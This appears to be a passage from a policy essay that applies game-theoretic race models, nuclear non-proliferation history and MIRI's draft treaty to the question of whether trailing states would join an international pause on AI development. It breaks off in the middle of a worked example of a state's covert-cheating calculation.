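If the winner takes all, the leader pauses whatever its rival does. The trailing state races, because it expects a payoff of 0.15 from racing and 0.12 from pausing. This outcome, called Subversion, is worse for the two states combined than if both paused. The trailing state gains 0.03, but the leader's payoff falls by nearly half, and both face a 6% risk of catastrophe (38% × 15%).

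If the loser instead keeps 30% of what the winner gets, the trailing state expects 0.38 from pausing and 0.34 from racing, so it pauses, although the gap and the danger are the same as before. A joint pause preserves the leader's better odds, so the trailing state loses 88% of the time if it pauses and 62% if it races. It therefore benefits more often from a milder defeat when it pauses. This adds 0.26 to the value of pausing (0.88 × 0.3) but only 0.19 to that of racing (0.62 × 0.3). With these numbers, the trailing state switches to pausing once *W* falls below about 0.88.

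In these terms, the dispute over decisive advantage is largely about *W*. If a nuclear arsenal would still protect the loser, *W* is lower and the trailing state risks less by pausing. The leader can also try to lower *W* by promising to share the benefits. In the model the leader loses nothing by doing this, since the winner still receives 1, but a real leader would have to give something up, and the trailing state would have to believe the promise.

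Greater uncertainty also favors pausing. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the trailing state pauses whenever *C* exceeds about 1.6, even when the winner takes all, because racing raises its chance of winning only from 27% to 44% instead of tripling it. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build ASI. But the two states' chances of winning always add up to 100%, so one of them always succeeds, and σ actually measures luck. The model therefore doesn't cover a government that thinks ASI may be impossible.

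A larger problem is that, in the model, the odds are the same after a joint race as after a joint pause, so both states prefer the joint pause at every value of *C* and *W*. The model therefore leaves out the case of a trailing state that refuses to pause because it expects to catch up during the race.

### Why the models disagree about a wide gap

In Roussel's model, a trailing state is less willing to pause the further behind it is. With σ at 0.1 and a winner that takes all, it pauses at a *C* of 1.6 if the two states are level, but it needs a *C* of 3.6 at a gap of 0.2 and almost 4.2 when the gap is huge. Only the winner can cause a catastrophe in this model, so a state that is almost certain to lose risks almost nothing by racing. It also gains very little. At a gap of 0.5 and a *C* of 3, it expects 0.012 from racing and 0.007 from pausing, so it would do better to pause if running a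 race cost more than about 0.005.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman reached the more intuitive result in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), an early model on which most of the later ones build. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that it is the extreme case of their own, in which the state with the higher performance wins for certain. Each state chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and every bit of safety costs it an equal amount of performance. Enmity, written η, measures how much a state loses if its rival wins. When both know the gap, they choose

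leader: min(1, D/η)

trailing state: (1 − η) × min(1, D/η).

With enmity at 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the trailing state chooses 0.2. If the gap widens to 0.5, the leader chooses 1 and the trailing state chooses 0.5. Both choose more safety because reducing it can no longer change who wins.

However, a trailing state that faces a total enemy (η = 1) chooses no safety at all, however wide the gap. In the model, disaster and defeat by a total enemy both have a payoff of zero, so the state has nothing to lose. Roussel and colleagues allow a disaster to be worse than any defeat, which is why a trailing state in their model can prefer to pause even when the winner takes all. Much of the disagreement between pessimists and optimists about a pause stems from whether they assume that disaster is worse than defeat.

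The working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that the danger depends on how capable the trailing state is. It models a race in which, in each period, a state can deploy its best technology, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and learn. The winner receives 0 and the loser receives −*e*, where *e* is enmity, but both receive −1 if there is a disaster. Since *e* is always less than 1, both would rather lose than have a disaster.

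In this model, a laggard knows how to build only a crude version of the technology, which is risky to deploy. If it waits until it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely. It deploys the crude version anyway if it badly wants to avoid losing and the crude version has a decent chance of working. A laggard too weak for its technology to work holds back. Stafford and colleagues conclude that a frustrated but capable laggard can make a race more dangerous than a tie would.

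A state with no hope of winning gives up in Stafford and colleagues' model but races in Roussel's, because the models differ on who can cause a catastrophe. In Stafford and colleagues' model, any deployment can go wrong, including one by a state that was never going to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find a similar pattern when they let the loser's tests cause disasters too. As long as losing is less bad than a disaster, the weakest states become more careful and moderately strong ones take the most risk. The assumption that a losing state can cause a disaster seems more realistic for AI, since a badly controlled system could do harm before it gave anyone a decisive lead.

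In the race model, a trailing state's capability is its chance of winning despite inferior technology. China is only months behind in released AI models, which makes it look more like a capable laggard than a hopeless one, but the length of the lag does not measure that chance.

Safety research can also encourage racing, because a state may deploy technology it would otherwise have held back if each deployment becomes less dangerous. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with enmity at 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful technology at every stage if the risk per attempt is below about 17%. Above that, the laggard may hold back. A leader that shared its safety techniques could therefore lead a rival to join the race. Once both states would deploy regardless, which is more likely when they are bitter enemies, this effect disappears and safer technology simply means fewer disasters.

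### When knowing the gap makes things worse

Transparency rules would make it easier for a trailing state to learn its rival's capabilities, which can make it more or less inclined to race. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that two states compete less if they learn that they are far apart in capabilities, but that each has more reason to cut corners on safety if they learn that they are close.

Which effect is stronger depends on decisiveness, *m*, which is Emery-Xu and colleagues' term for how reliably a small lead in performance produces victory. It is the inverse of Roussel's σ, so the worked case above has a decisiveness of 10. In one of their examples, where enmity is 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. Armstrong and his co-authors had found that openness between bitter enemies raises the danger. According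 to Emery-Xu and colleagues, that result depends on assuming that the better performer always wins, and it reverses if luck plays a large enough part in the race.

Secrecy is also dangerous, because a state that knows it is weak but doesn't know how strong its rival is takes greater risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues point to the missile race of the late 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his missile production, the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built faster. By 1961, when the United States discovered the mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. They also give an example of the opposite problem, in which revealing a lead spurs the rival to catch up. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 publicly demonstrated a small Soviet lead, and the United States gave its own satellite program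 higher priority and launched a satellite within four months.

These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but they do not test the model. They involve the same two rivals in the same years, and neither includes a measure of how much safety anyone gave up. The model also omits agreements, and a trailing state that reports its chips under a binding cap is in a different position from one that only learns how close the race is.

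Decisiveness probably changes with time. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest it is low while nobody knows which approach will work, and rises as the remaining steps become clear. They cite the atomic bomb as an example. Around 1940, physicists in several countries were still publishing on fission, and estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. If AI follows the same course, governments should exchange information early, because exchanging it late in the race could lead a trailing state to sprint.

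### A trust problem or a prisoner's dilemma

Opponents of a pause often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would be better off cooperating, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. If so, a trailing state would race even if it were certain that the leader had stopped. If the race is instead a trust problem, also called a coordination game or a stag hunt, each player prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. A trailing state would then need only reassurance that the leader would stop too.

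Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, give an exact condition for telling them apart. Two identical countries choose between normal and accelerated development of AGI. The first to succeed receives *A*, the second receives *B*, and if either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*. A country that holds back while the other accelerates wins with probability *x*, which is less than one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

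(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a coordination game if *c* is larger. The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival holds back.

If the two states in the worked case start level, one that holds back against a racing rival has an 18% chance of winning, so accelerating is worth 0.32 when the winner takes all. That is less than the expected loss of 0.45 from a 15% risk of losing 3, so the states face a coordination game. Roussel's model gives the same result at parity. When the leader is ahead by 0.2, however, the same danger produces Subversion, an outcome that cannot occur between identical countries. The RAND model explains how equal states get trapped in a race, but it has no trailing state, and unequal payoffs are among its acknowledged omissions.

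They also let the choice repeat until AGI arrives, with each round bringing ordinary economic returns from AI. Cooperation can then survive even when accelerating would be the better choice in a single round, provided that normal development earns enough in the meantime. Suppose accelerating alone brings a net gain of 0.1. If there is a 10% chance that AGI arrives in each round, normal development has to earn only 0.011 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 0.1 more. An agreement that suits both countries while AGI looks distant may therefore stop suiting them as AGI approaches. It is also far from clear that normal development would earn more at all, because a country that accelerates alone may well win customers from its rival.

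Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race to build artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a trust problem if its supporters' own assumptions are correct. Those who want the United States to race assume that ASI would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman reply that a technology able to defeat any army would also give rivals a reason to attack before it was finished, be a mortal danger if its developers lost control, and free its owners from democratic checks. A state that cares about survival should want none of this, so it should race only if it expects its rival to.

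They therefore conclude that verification need not be perfect. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. According to the text, a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0, although the printed table reverses these two payoffs. With the payoffs in the text, a state should hold back if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This threshold rises as mutual restraint becomes less valuable, and would be one in two if mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10.

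In their other example, an agreement has to achieve more. The United States sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds ASI, and a 20% risk that China will build it if the United States does not. If Washington considers the two outcomes equally bad, it builds. An agreement would have to bring the risk of a Chinese ASI below 10% to make restraint the better choice, unless the additional dangers of war and concentrated power had already done so.

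How far behind the trailing state is also matters. From the thresholds in Roussel's model, it follows that Trust can exist only if

D < (1 − s) + σ ln s,

which is about 0.13 for the values in the worked case. A paused leader has to fear a racing rival only if racing could bring that rival roughly level. When the gap is wider, one of the states has a best choice that does not depend on the other: either the trailing state races regardless, or the leader pauses regardless. Reassurance can therefore solve the problem between near equals. In the worked case with a winner that takes all, it would achieve nothing, because the trailing state races precisely when it is sure that the leader has paused.

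### When governments disagree about the danger

MIRI makes the strongest claim about self-interest. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to its book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that no state that understood superintelligence would race to build it. It claims that nobody is close to being able to control such a system, so whoever finished first would die along with everyone else. On this view, a trailing state is not at a disadvantage, because it would gain nothing by finishing first.

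The conclusion follows from the premise. Even a trailing state that sees defeat as losing everything gains from winning only if *s* > (1 − *s*)*C*. When *C* is 3, victory is worth less than defeat if the risk of catastrophe is above 25%, and MIRI considers catastrophe close to certain.

A trailing state will pause only if it believes the risk of racing is high enough. The paper concedes that a reckless state might race if it believed it had a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of extinction, and that some state may see the odds this way. In the worked case, the winner takes all, and *C* is how bad extinction is relative to how good victory is. The trailing state pauses at a *C* of 3.6 if it puts the risk of racing at 15%. If it puts the risk at 5% and expects the same gain in speed, it pauses only when *C* exceeds about 12.7, so it may still race even if it regards extinction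 as ten times as bad as victory is good.

MIRI's historical comparison is weaker than its logic. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* points out that North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons against an enemy, because nobody wins a nuclear war. But North Korea did build them, in defiance of international law, and MIRI regards building superintelligence as the fatal step. The nuclear record therefore supports the claim that leaders avoid obvious suicide, but it does not show that they avoid developing something dangerous. After 1945, leaders also knew what a nuclear weapon would do, whereas researchers still disagree about what superintelligence would do.

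Roussel and colleagues treat *C* as an objective fact that both states share, and leave differing beliefs to future work. Their formulas can still show what happens when the states disagree. Assume, as before, that the gap is 0.2 and the winner takes all, but that the leader thinks *C* is 10 while the trailing state thinks it is 2. The leader pauses, but the trailing state races because it expects 0.21 from racing and 0.12 from pausing. The leader's expected payoff then drops from 0.88 to 0.06. The leader's fear doesn't change the trailing state's choice, and neither does better verification, since the trailing state already knows that the leader has paused.

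Near parity, a false suspicion about a rival's estimate of the danger can do as much damage as a real disagreement over it. At a gap of 0.05, two states that both put *C* at 5 are in Trust, and each would match the other's pause. But the trailing state would race if it put *C* below 2.2, and if the leader wrongly suspects that it does, the leader races. Katzke and Futerman suggest that states could establish trust largely by proving to each other that they are rational. Such proof would not be enough here, because a rational state with a low estimate of the danger would still race.

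Governments also have reasons to misrepresent what they believe. A trailing state may exaggerate its fear to persuade the leader to stop, or hide it so that the leader offers more for its signature. Sacrifices, such as closing a large training project before any agreement exists, would be better evidence of a state's beliefs than speeches.

Some evidence suggests that concern is growing. Roussel and colleagues cite the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and collected more than 30,000 signatures, polls in which about 60% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI summit in Bletchley that November. They conclude that the perceived harm of losing control is rising, which improves the prospects for a moratorium. But the polls cover only Americans, and the declaration doesn't require anyone to stop. *C* is also a ratio,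 so it may stay the same or fall if a government comes to fear AI more but also expects more from winning. President Trump's reluctance to add guardrails would fit a government that worries about the danger but values the lead more.

A fearful leader that cannot change its rival's mind can still influence what the rival does. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* relies on pressure from a coalition of major powers, and ultimately on force. The leader could instead make losing the race less bad for its rival. In the example where the trailing state puts *C* at 2, it would pause if *W* fell below about 0.66, meaning that the loser could count on at least a third of what the winner received. The leader has far more at stake than its rival gains by racing, so it could offer generous terms and still be better off.

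*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the trailing state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The deal is self-enforcing because each side does better by keeping it. When the rewards of technological leadership are high, however, it can prevent a race only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large.

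## What a weaker state asks for before it joins

If a leading state wants a trailing state to stop, the two have to agree on the level at which each stops and on what the trailing state gets in return. The trailing state may need nothing in return for accepting a cap that lets it catch up, but it may reject one that keeps it in second place, whatever the leader is willing to offer.

### How four kinds of limit change the ranking

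Suppose a single number could measure a country's AI capability. The leader is at 100, the trailing state at 60 and a newcomer at 10. Without an agreement, they gain 20, 12 and 4 points a year. The table shows where these invented countries would be after five years.

| Terms | Leader | Trailing state | Newcomer | Gap between leader and trailing state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 60 | 10 | 40 |
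| No agreement | 200 | 120 | 30 | 80 |
| Equal cap at 100 | 100 | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| Equal cap at 150 | 150 | 120 | 30 | 30 |
| Caps at 1.5 times present strength | 150 | 90 | 15 | 60 |
| Halt at current capability | 100 | 60 | 10 | 40 |
| Ban on newcomers, trailing state exempt | 200 | 120 | 10 | 80 |
| Ban on newcomers, trailing state included | 200 | 60 | 10 | 140 |

An equal cap at the leader's present level closes the gap in just over three years. A higher equal cap also ends in parity, but the gap widens first. With a cap of 150, the leader reaches the limit after two and a half years. The trailing state is then at 90 and needs another five years to catch up. A government that fears what the leader might do with a temporary lead may not want to wait that long.

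Caps proportional to current strength keep the trailing state at 60% of the leader's capability, but in this example the gap still grows from 40 points to 60 before it stops. If both states had to halve their capability instead, the gap would shrink to 20 points. Proportional caps also write a state's lower rank into the treaty, which Japan came to resent in the naval treaties between the world wars.

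A halt to AI development keeps the gap between a weaker state and the leaders from growing, but doesn't close it. A ban on newcomers lets the existing powers keep racing each other, so its effect on a weaker state depends on whether that state counts as a newcomer. If it is exempt, it loses nothing and gains protection from countries further behind, but if the ban includes it, it ends up further behind than it would with no agreement.

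As in the earlier race example, a trailing state that expects to catch up judges the terms differently. Gaining 30 points a year, it would reach 210 in five years, so an equal cap at 100 would take away a lead it expected to have. Only a ban that exempts it would leave it no worse off. The leader in the table also does best under a ban on newcomers, so the two strongest countries may find it easier to agree on limits for everyone else than for themselves.

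Real caps apply to computing power, which complicates the comparison. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft of November 2025, cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If the leader's secret methods are a year ahead, it can do with 10²⁴ operations what its rival would need 3 × 10²⁴ to match. An equal compute cap would preserve part of the gap until those methods spread. A limit on the size of each training run also doesn't limit how many copies of a model a country can run, so the United States would keep the advantage of its larger computing capacity.

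### Two classes of member in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, is the best-known ban on newcomers. It recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The five may keep their weapons but must not help anyone else get them.

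Some researchers want a similar treaty for AI hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Belfield's proposal for a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would serve as an NPT for the most advanced AI chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) leaves open how governments could encourage others to take part, and the nuclear case is most useful on that question.

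States without nuclear weapons accepted the NPT's unequal terms partly because their neighbors did too. A country that had no bomb and did not especially want one gained a monitored promise that its regional rivals would not build one either. The treaty also recognized a right to civil nuclear technology, and according to MIRI, its preamble even mentions sharing by-products of weapons work. In return for others' restraint, the nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, but the treaty set no deadline and no penalty for failure.

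The states most capable of building a bomb got their main compensation outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. West Germany and Japan had American protection, but they still took until 1975 and 1976 to ratify, partly because they feared that inspections would expose their civil nuclear industries to competitors who did not have to accept any. In December 1967, President Johnson had tried to address this complaint by offering to open American nuclear facilities, except those important to national security, to the same inspectors.

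### Why India refused

India took part in the Geneva negotiations but declined to sign. It had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964, early enough to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state. The treaty would therefore have accepted the arsenal of India's stronger neighbor while forbidding India to build its own. India was in the position of the trailing state in the last row of the table.

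A security guarantee might have made up for this, but India was non-aligned and had no nuclear ally. In 1967, its government sent the senior official L. K. Jha to Moscow and Washington to explore a guarantee, but he did not get a firm one. The following June, the UN Security Council passed a resolution on helping non-nuclear members of the treaty if someone attacked them with nuclear weapons. India abstained. Any of the Council's permanent members could have vetoed action under the resolution.

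Indian diplomats also objected in principle to a treaty that stopped new arsenals but let existing ones grow. This objection persisted after India's nuclear tests in 1998, when Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, wrote in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* that the 1995 decision to extend the NPT indefinitely had made the five powers' privilege permanent.

It is hard to say how much India's objection to inequality mattered by itself, since its security interests also favored staying out. Mexico and Sweden pressed the nuclear powers hard on disarmament and joined anyway. Unlike Mexico, India had a nuclear rival, and unlike West Germany, it had no protector. It also had the scientists and reactors to make a bomb. The complaint about inequality seems to have kept a state from joining only when that state also faced a serious threat and had the means to meet it alone.

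China today has the means to build frontier models, and it would probably be exempt from any AI treaty that banned newcomers. The banned states would be middle powers, few of which could build a frontier model without imported chips. A treaty that exempted the United States but banned China would be much closer to the one India refused.

### How far guarantees, sanctions and assistance explain membership

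Most statistical research is about why states built nuclear weapons or chose not to. Fewer studies are about why states joined the NPT, which is a separate decision. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 after Canada made ratification a condition of selling it a power reactor, but for months afterwards it still tried to buy a French plant that could have supplied plutonium for a bomb.

Security guarantees have the most consistent support. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber, in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), agree with Singh and Way that guarantees discourage weapons programs. Rebecca Davis Gibbons argues in *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022) that American diplomacy did much to make the treaty nearly universal, and that states already close to the United States needed less persuasion to join. Guarantees and pressure often came from the same government, so their effects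 are hard to separate. Guarantees also went to states that Washington already considered important, and those states may have differed from others in unmeasured ways.

Sanctions appear to work better as a threat than as a punishment. Nicholas Miller finds in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that American sanctions rarely stopped a nuclear weapons program already under way. But after US laws in the late 1970s made sanctions credible, states that depended on the United States became less likely to start one. The states that went ahead were mostly isolated ones with less to lose, which made sanctions look less effective than they were.

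Civil assistance has a more troubling record. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) that countries that received IAEA help related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons. Countries already interested in a bomb may have asked for that help, so it did not necessarily cause their interest. Either way, the promise of technology attracted some of the states that the treaty most needed to restrain.

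This evidence suggests that a security guarantee would be more likely than a gift of technology to persuade a state that mainly fears attack to join an AI agreement, and that threats work on states that trade heavily with the country making them. We can infer little from it about China, because no NPT member was a near-equal rival that the United States had to win over by accepting limits on itself.

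### What MIRI's draft offers and what it leaves out

MIRI's draft puts the same prohibition on every party, including the United States. A weaker state might still want several things from it: an end to the leader's advance, access to useful AI, a say in the rules, independence from foreign suppliers, and protection if somebody cheats. The draft meets some of these demands well, often at the expense of others.

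**US-Chinese leadership.** An Executive Council governs the agreement, and its only members at first are the United States and China. The Council acts by consensus, and each member can veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement from day to day. This gives China the same authority as the United States even though it is behind in AI, which should appeal to a government that wants both security and status.

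Parties outside the Council get much less. They can recommend amendments, which take effect when the Council agrees on them, and the Council chooses which of them may attend its discussions. They can ask for an inspection of a suspicious site, but the Council must approve it by consensus, so either superpower could block an inspection of itself. MIRI expects that states with enough power will bargain their way onto the Council. That would help Britain or France more than a country with little to offer.

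MIRI has also proposed an alternative to the two-member council. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the organization's book, has a 15-member council, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected seats. Each member has one vote, no member has a veto, and a majority can order an inspection. Smaller states would have good reason to prefer this version, but China would lose its veto and American allies could outvote it. The terms that attract China, the strongest trailing state, are therefore poor terms for weaker states.

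The November draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models above 10²³. Leading developers already exceed these limits; DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. But countries may keep their existing models, and MIRI counts between 50 and 100 that had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. The equal cap would therefore act much like a halt at first for the United States and China, while a country that had never trained a model that large could still advance to the limit.

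The cap addresses a trailing state's fear that the leader will pull further ahead. It leaves the existing lead in place, and a parallel ban on research into better methods would slow the trailing state's efforts to catch up. MIRI nonetheless says that its proposed agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". That is truer of the long run than of the day of signing, when American companies would still have their best models and most of the world's AI chips but could no longer use them to extend their lead.

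Independence is less well protected. Any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, and either can refuse. The lower limit is about a week's work for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The developer must hand over its code for review and let staff see its training data. The inspectors may not remove data, but the technical body shares information about declared runs with both superpowers. In the book's version, the agency shares such information only if it finds a violation. A country that wants its own model to avoid relying on foreign ones, as Russia says it does, would have to let foreigners it distrusts examine that model.

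**Access to supervised chips.** Under the draft, only parties may own large groups of AI chips, which must sit in monitored facilities. Sales between parties get a presumption of approval. For China this could be the draft's most valuable clause, because it would replace American export controls with a legal way to buy advanced chips. Middle powers would gain secure access to hardware they cannot make.

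The draft restricts sales of chipmaking machines much more tightly. The whole Council must consent before one party sells them to another, and it must consider the risk that the buyer will later leave. The United States could therefore keep China from buying the equipment it most needs for an independent chip industry. The draft also permits verification devices that let the Council switch off chips remotely if it cannot confirm that a country is complying, so a state could need others' permission to use chips it owns.

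**Cost-sharing.** Council members pay the regular budget, so at first the United States and China would cover it alone. In an essay on countries that stay outside the agreement, the MIRI Technical Governance Team expects smaller states to hesitate because monitoring costs more relative to their economies and they have less intelligence capacity to build on. It suggests technical assistance and cost-sharing for poorer members, and expects monitoring to be cheaper for those that join later.

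This removes a practical obstacle but doesn't compensate anyone for giving up an AI industry. It also gives the superpowers influence. In the book's version, every party contributes on a scale based on the UN's, and the parties adopt the budget together. Weaker states may have to pay their share to get a vote.

**Trade penalties for outsiders.** Non-members could not buy AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and the team's essay adds import bans on their AI services. These bans are meant to stop companies outside the agreement from undercutting those that pay to comply. If a country with many advanced chips still refuses to join, the team recommends broader trade restrictions, sanctions and visa bans.

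All of this makes staying out worse without giving a disadvantaged state anything it wants. Miller's results suggest that can be enough for a country that depends on American or Chinese trade. Under the draft, outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member states through the cloud, although MIRI says members could end that access too. Taiwan is a special case because it makes most of the world's AI chips but may not be able to join as a state. MIRI would copy Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, under which it accepts IAEA inspections without belonging to the NPT.

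The draft lets any party take graduated protective actions if there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, the party should first try trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It may then use cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A government that acts must state publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop, and may not use the threat as an excuse to seize territory or change a regime.

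These rules apply to both members and non-members, so they offer a trailing state some assurance that others will help stop a rival that breaks the agreement. That assurance is weakest against the superpowers, where a small state needs it most, because it has few ways to disable an American or Chinese data center. Either superpower could disable a data center in the small state, and members promise not to retaliate if the action is properly limited. The Council then reviews whether the action was necessary. Under Article XII of the book's version, the Council must also report to all the parties, which gives smaller states a hearing but no power to stop an attack.

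### Certification instead of a cap

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a milder arrangement in which a new International AI Organization would certify whole countries, as aviation and anti-money-laundering bodies assess countries rather than individual airlines or banks. A country would pass if its regulation of civilian AI met international standards. Certified countries could ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and stop exporting specialized hardware to those countries. Certification could require a country to adopt both measures.

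Any country can qualify for certification by meeting the same standards, so none is permanently held to a lower status. This addresses the complaint about unequal treatment but does not narrow the capability gap. A leading state with a strict regulator could stay certified while extending its lead. Certification is therefore a better fit for a state that wants market access than for one that fears a rival will gain a decisive advantage.

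The penalty works only if enough large markets take part. Suppose an uncertified country earns 10 units a year from exports that contain AI, and meeting the standards would cost it 4. It gains from certification once certified countries buy more than 40% of those exports. Until then, it and every country in its position do better to wait. Scholefield and colleagues point out that adoption by the United States and China could create a powerful incentive for others. They also cite research by Hoffman and others that treaties have been more effective when they concern trade or finance and can be enforced. But this doesn't explain what would lead those two countries, the largest markets and the leading AI powers, to join.

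### What a leader could share

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) divide what a leading AI state might offer into the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and a share of the money those systems earn. A government could make any of these conditional on joining a safety agreement. As a precedent, they mention Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that promoted civil nuclear technology.

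The right offer depends on why the state feels disadvantaged. Chips and training for engineers help a country that wants to build its own systems. Access to AI systems through a company's servers is quicker to provide and easier to monitor, but the country still depends on the company for access. Money is the most flexible offer and is less directly useful for overtaking the leader, though a government could still spend it on a rival program.

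An offer also has to be better than what the state would get without joining. Anyone can already download models close to the frontier, and Dennis and colleagues note that prices keep falling. Ordinary access is therefore a weak incentive for a country with good infrastructure, though it may mean more to a poorer one. Early in 2025, Dennis and colleagues estimated that sending a million tokens (fragments of text) to a leading model and receiving a million back cost about $18, or 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. About a third of the world's people also lack reliable internet access, so lower prices alone would not give them access to models.

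A joint laboratory would share the work itself. Scholefield and colleagues describe several versions. Miotti and Wasil propose that a Multinational AGI Consortium develop all models above 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold for Bilge's laboratory. Cass-Beggs and others would set the threshold by risk instead of compute. A trailing state would gain directly, because the most advanced models would no longer belong to its rival. Its scientists would also learn the methods as they worked, so it would not have to rely on a promise of later results.

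The leader has more to lose from a joint laboratory, because it would give up its advantage and train researchers who could go home and use what they had learned. The laboratory would also need rules on who hosts it, who works there and who may use its models, and each of these could disadvantage a weaker state. There is also no agreement that such a laboratory would be safe. Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt an international institute from the limits they propose, and MIRI would consider a jointly monitored project only as part of the conditions for ending the halt it proposes.

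### When sharing makes matters worse

Sharing technology can strengthen the country it is supposed to restrain. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. AI chips pose a similar problem, since the same hardware can run a medical service or train a frontier model. Dennis and colleagues, citing Stafford and colleagues, also warn that shared technology can draw a lagging country into the race.

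A reliable cap weakens this objection. In the table, help that brings the trailing state to 100 sooner does the leader little harm if neither can go beyond 100. Without a cap, the same help may let the trailing state overtake the leader. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud companies check how customers use shared computing power, or that models be offered only through controlled services. These measures make sharing safer, but they also make the recipient more dependent.

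The leader can instead promise to share later, once AI has produced the wealth. But it may no longer need the other side's cooperation by then, which is an example of the commitment problem. In the worked case from the previous section, with a *C* of 3, the trailing state paused once it could count on about 12% of what the winner received. If the leader promises 30%, the trailing state has to believe the leader is at least 41% likely to pay. If the leader promises only 15%, that minimum rises to 82%. A leader that few governments trust would therefore have to promise far more than one with a good record.

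Rich countries have a poor record of keeping promises to weaker states. Only five of 31 met the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023, according to Dennis and colleagues. Security promises have failed too. Ukraine joined the NPT in 1994 as a non-nuclear state and gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory after Russia, the United States and Britain pledged to respect its borders, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

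A leading state can make its offer credible by handing over concessions at once, but they may help a rival. Delaying them is safer for the leader, but the weaker state can easily doubt that it will receive them. Delivering the concessions in stages, each tied to a verified step by the other side, would reduce both problems. This would work best while each side still had something to withhold, so it offers little protection against a sudden breakthrough.

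Pressure can confirm the weaker state's suspicions. Dennis and colleagues describe a leading state that restricts a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offers to ease the restriction in exchange for a signature. Chinese officials could see an offer of supervised chips this way, since Chinese companies could buy advanced American chips before October 2022. They might still accept if the chips were worth enough, but they would have little reason to regard the deal as generous. A state that comes to rely on foreign models also risks the supplier later threatening to cut it off.

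India's experience suggests that penalties can also weaken over time. After India's 1974 nuclear test, supplier countries formed a group to restrict nuclear exports, and the United States imposed sanctions again after the 1998 tests. India still did not join the NPT. In 2008, the suppliers agreed to resume civil nuclear trade with it, largely because Washington wanted a closer partnership. A large country outside an AI agreement could reasonably expect to become important enough for an exception too. Each exception would lead members that had accepted the limits to question what they had gained by joining.

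## Why a disadvantaged state might cheat while remaining a party

India openly refused to join the NPT. A state can instead sign an agreement, collect the benefits of membership and secretly build what it prohibits. This gives the state a head start over rivals who still believe that everyone is complying, an advantage that neither refusal nor open withdrawal offers.

### The cheating calculation

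A government considering a covert AI programme has to estimate how much the programme would raise its chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe, how likely other states are to discover it in time, and how they would respond. In the following invented example, winning is worth 100 units more than losing, and a trailing state has a 20% chance of winning if everyone complies.

1. A completed covert programme would raise that chance to 60%, which is worth 40 units.
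2. A secret project has fewer people to check its safety, so it adds 5 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe that would cost 300 units. This takes away 15 and leaves 25.
3. Other states have a 5% chance of discovering the programme each month. If it takes 12 months, they find it in time with a probability of 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.
4. Discovery costs the state 30 units, through sanctions, lost access to chips and a rival that resumes its own work.

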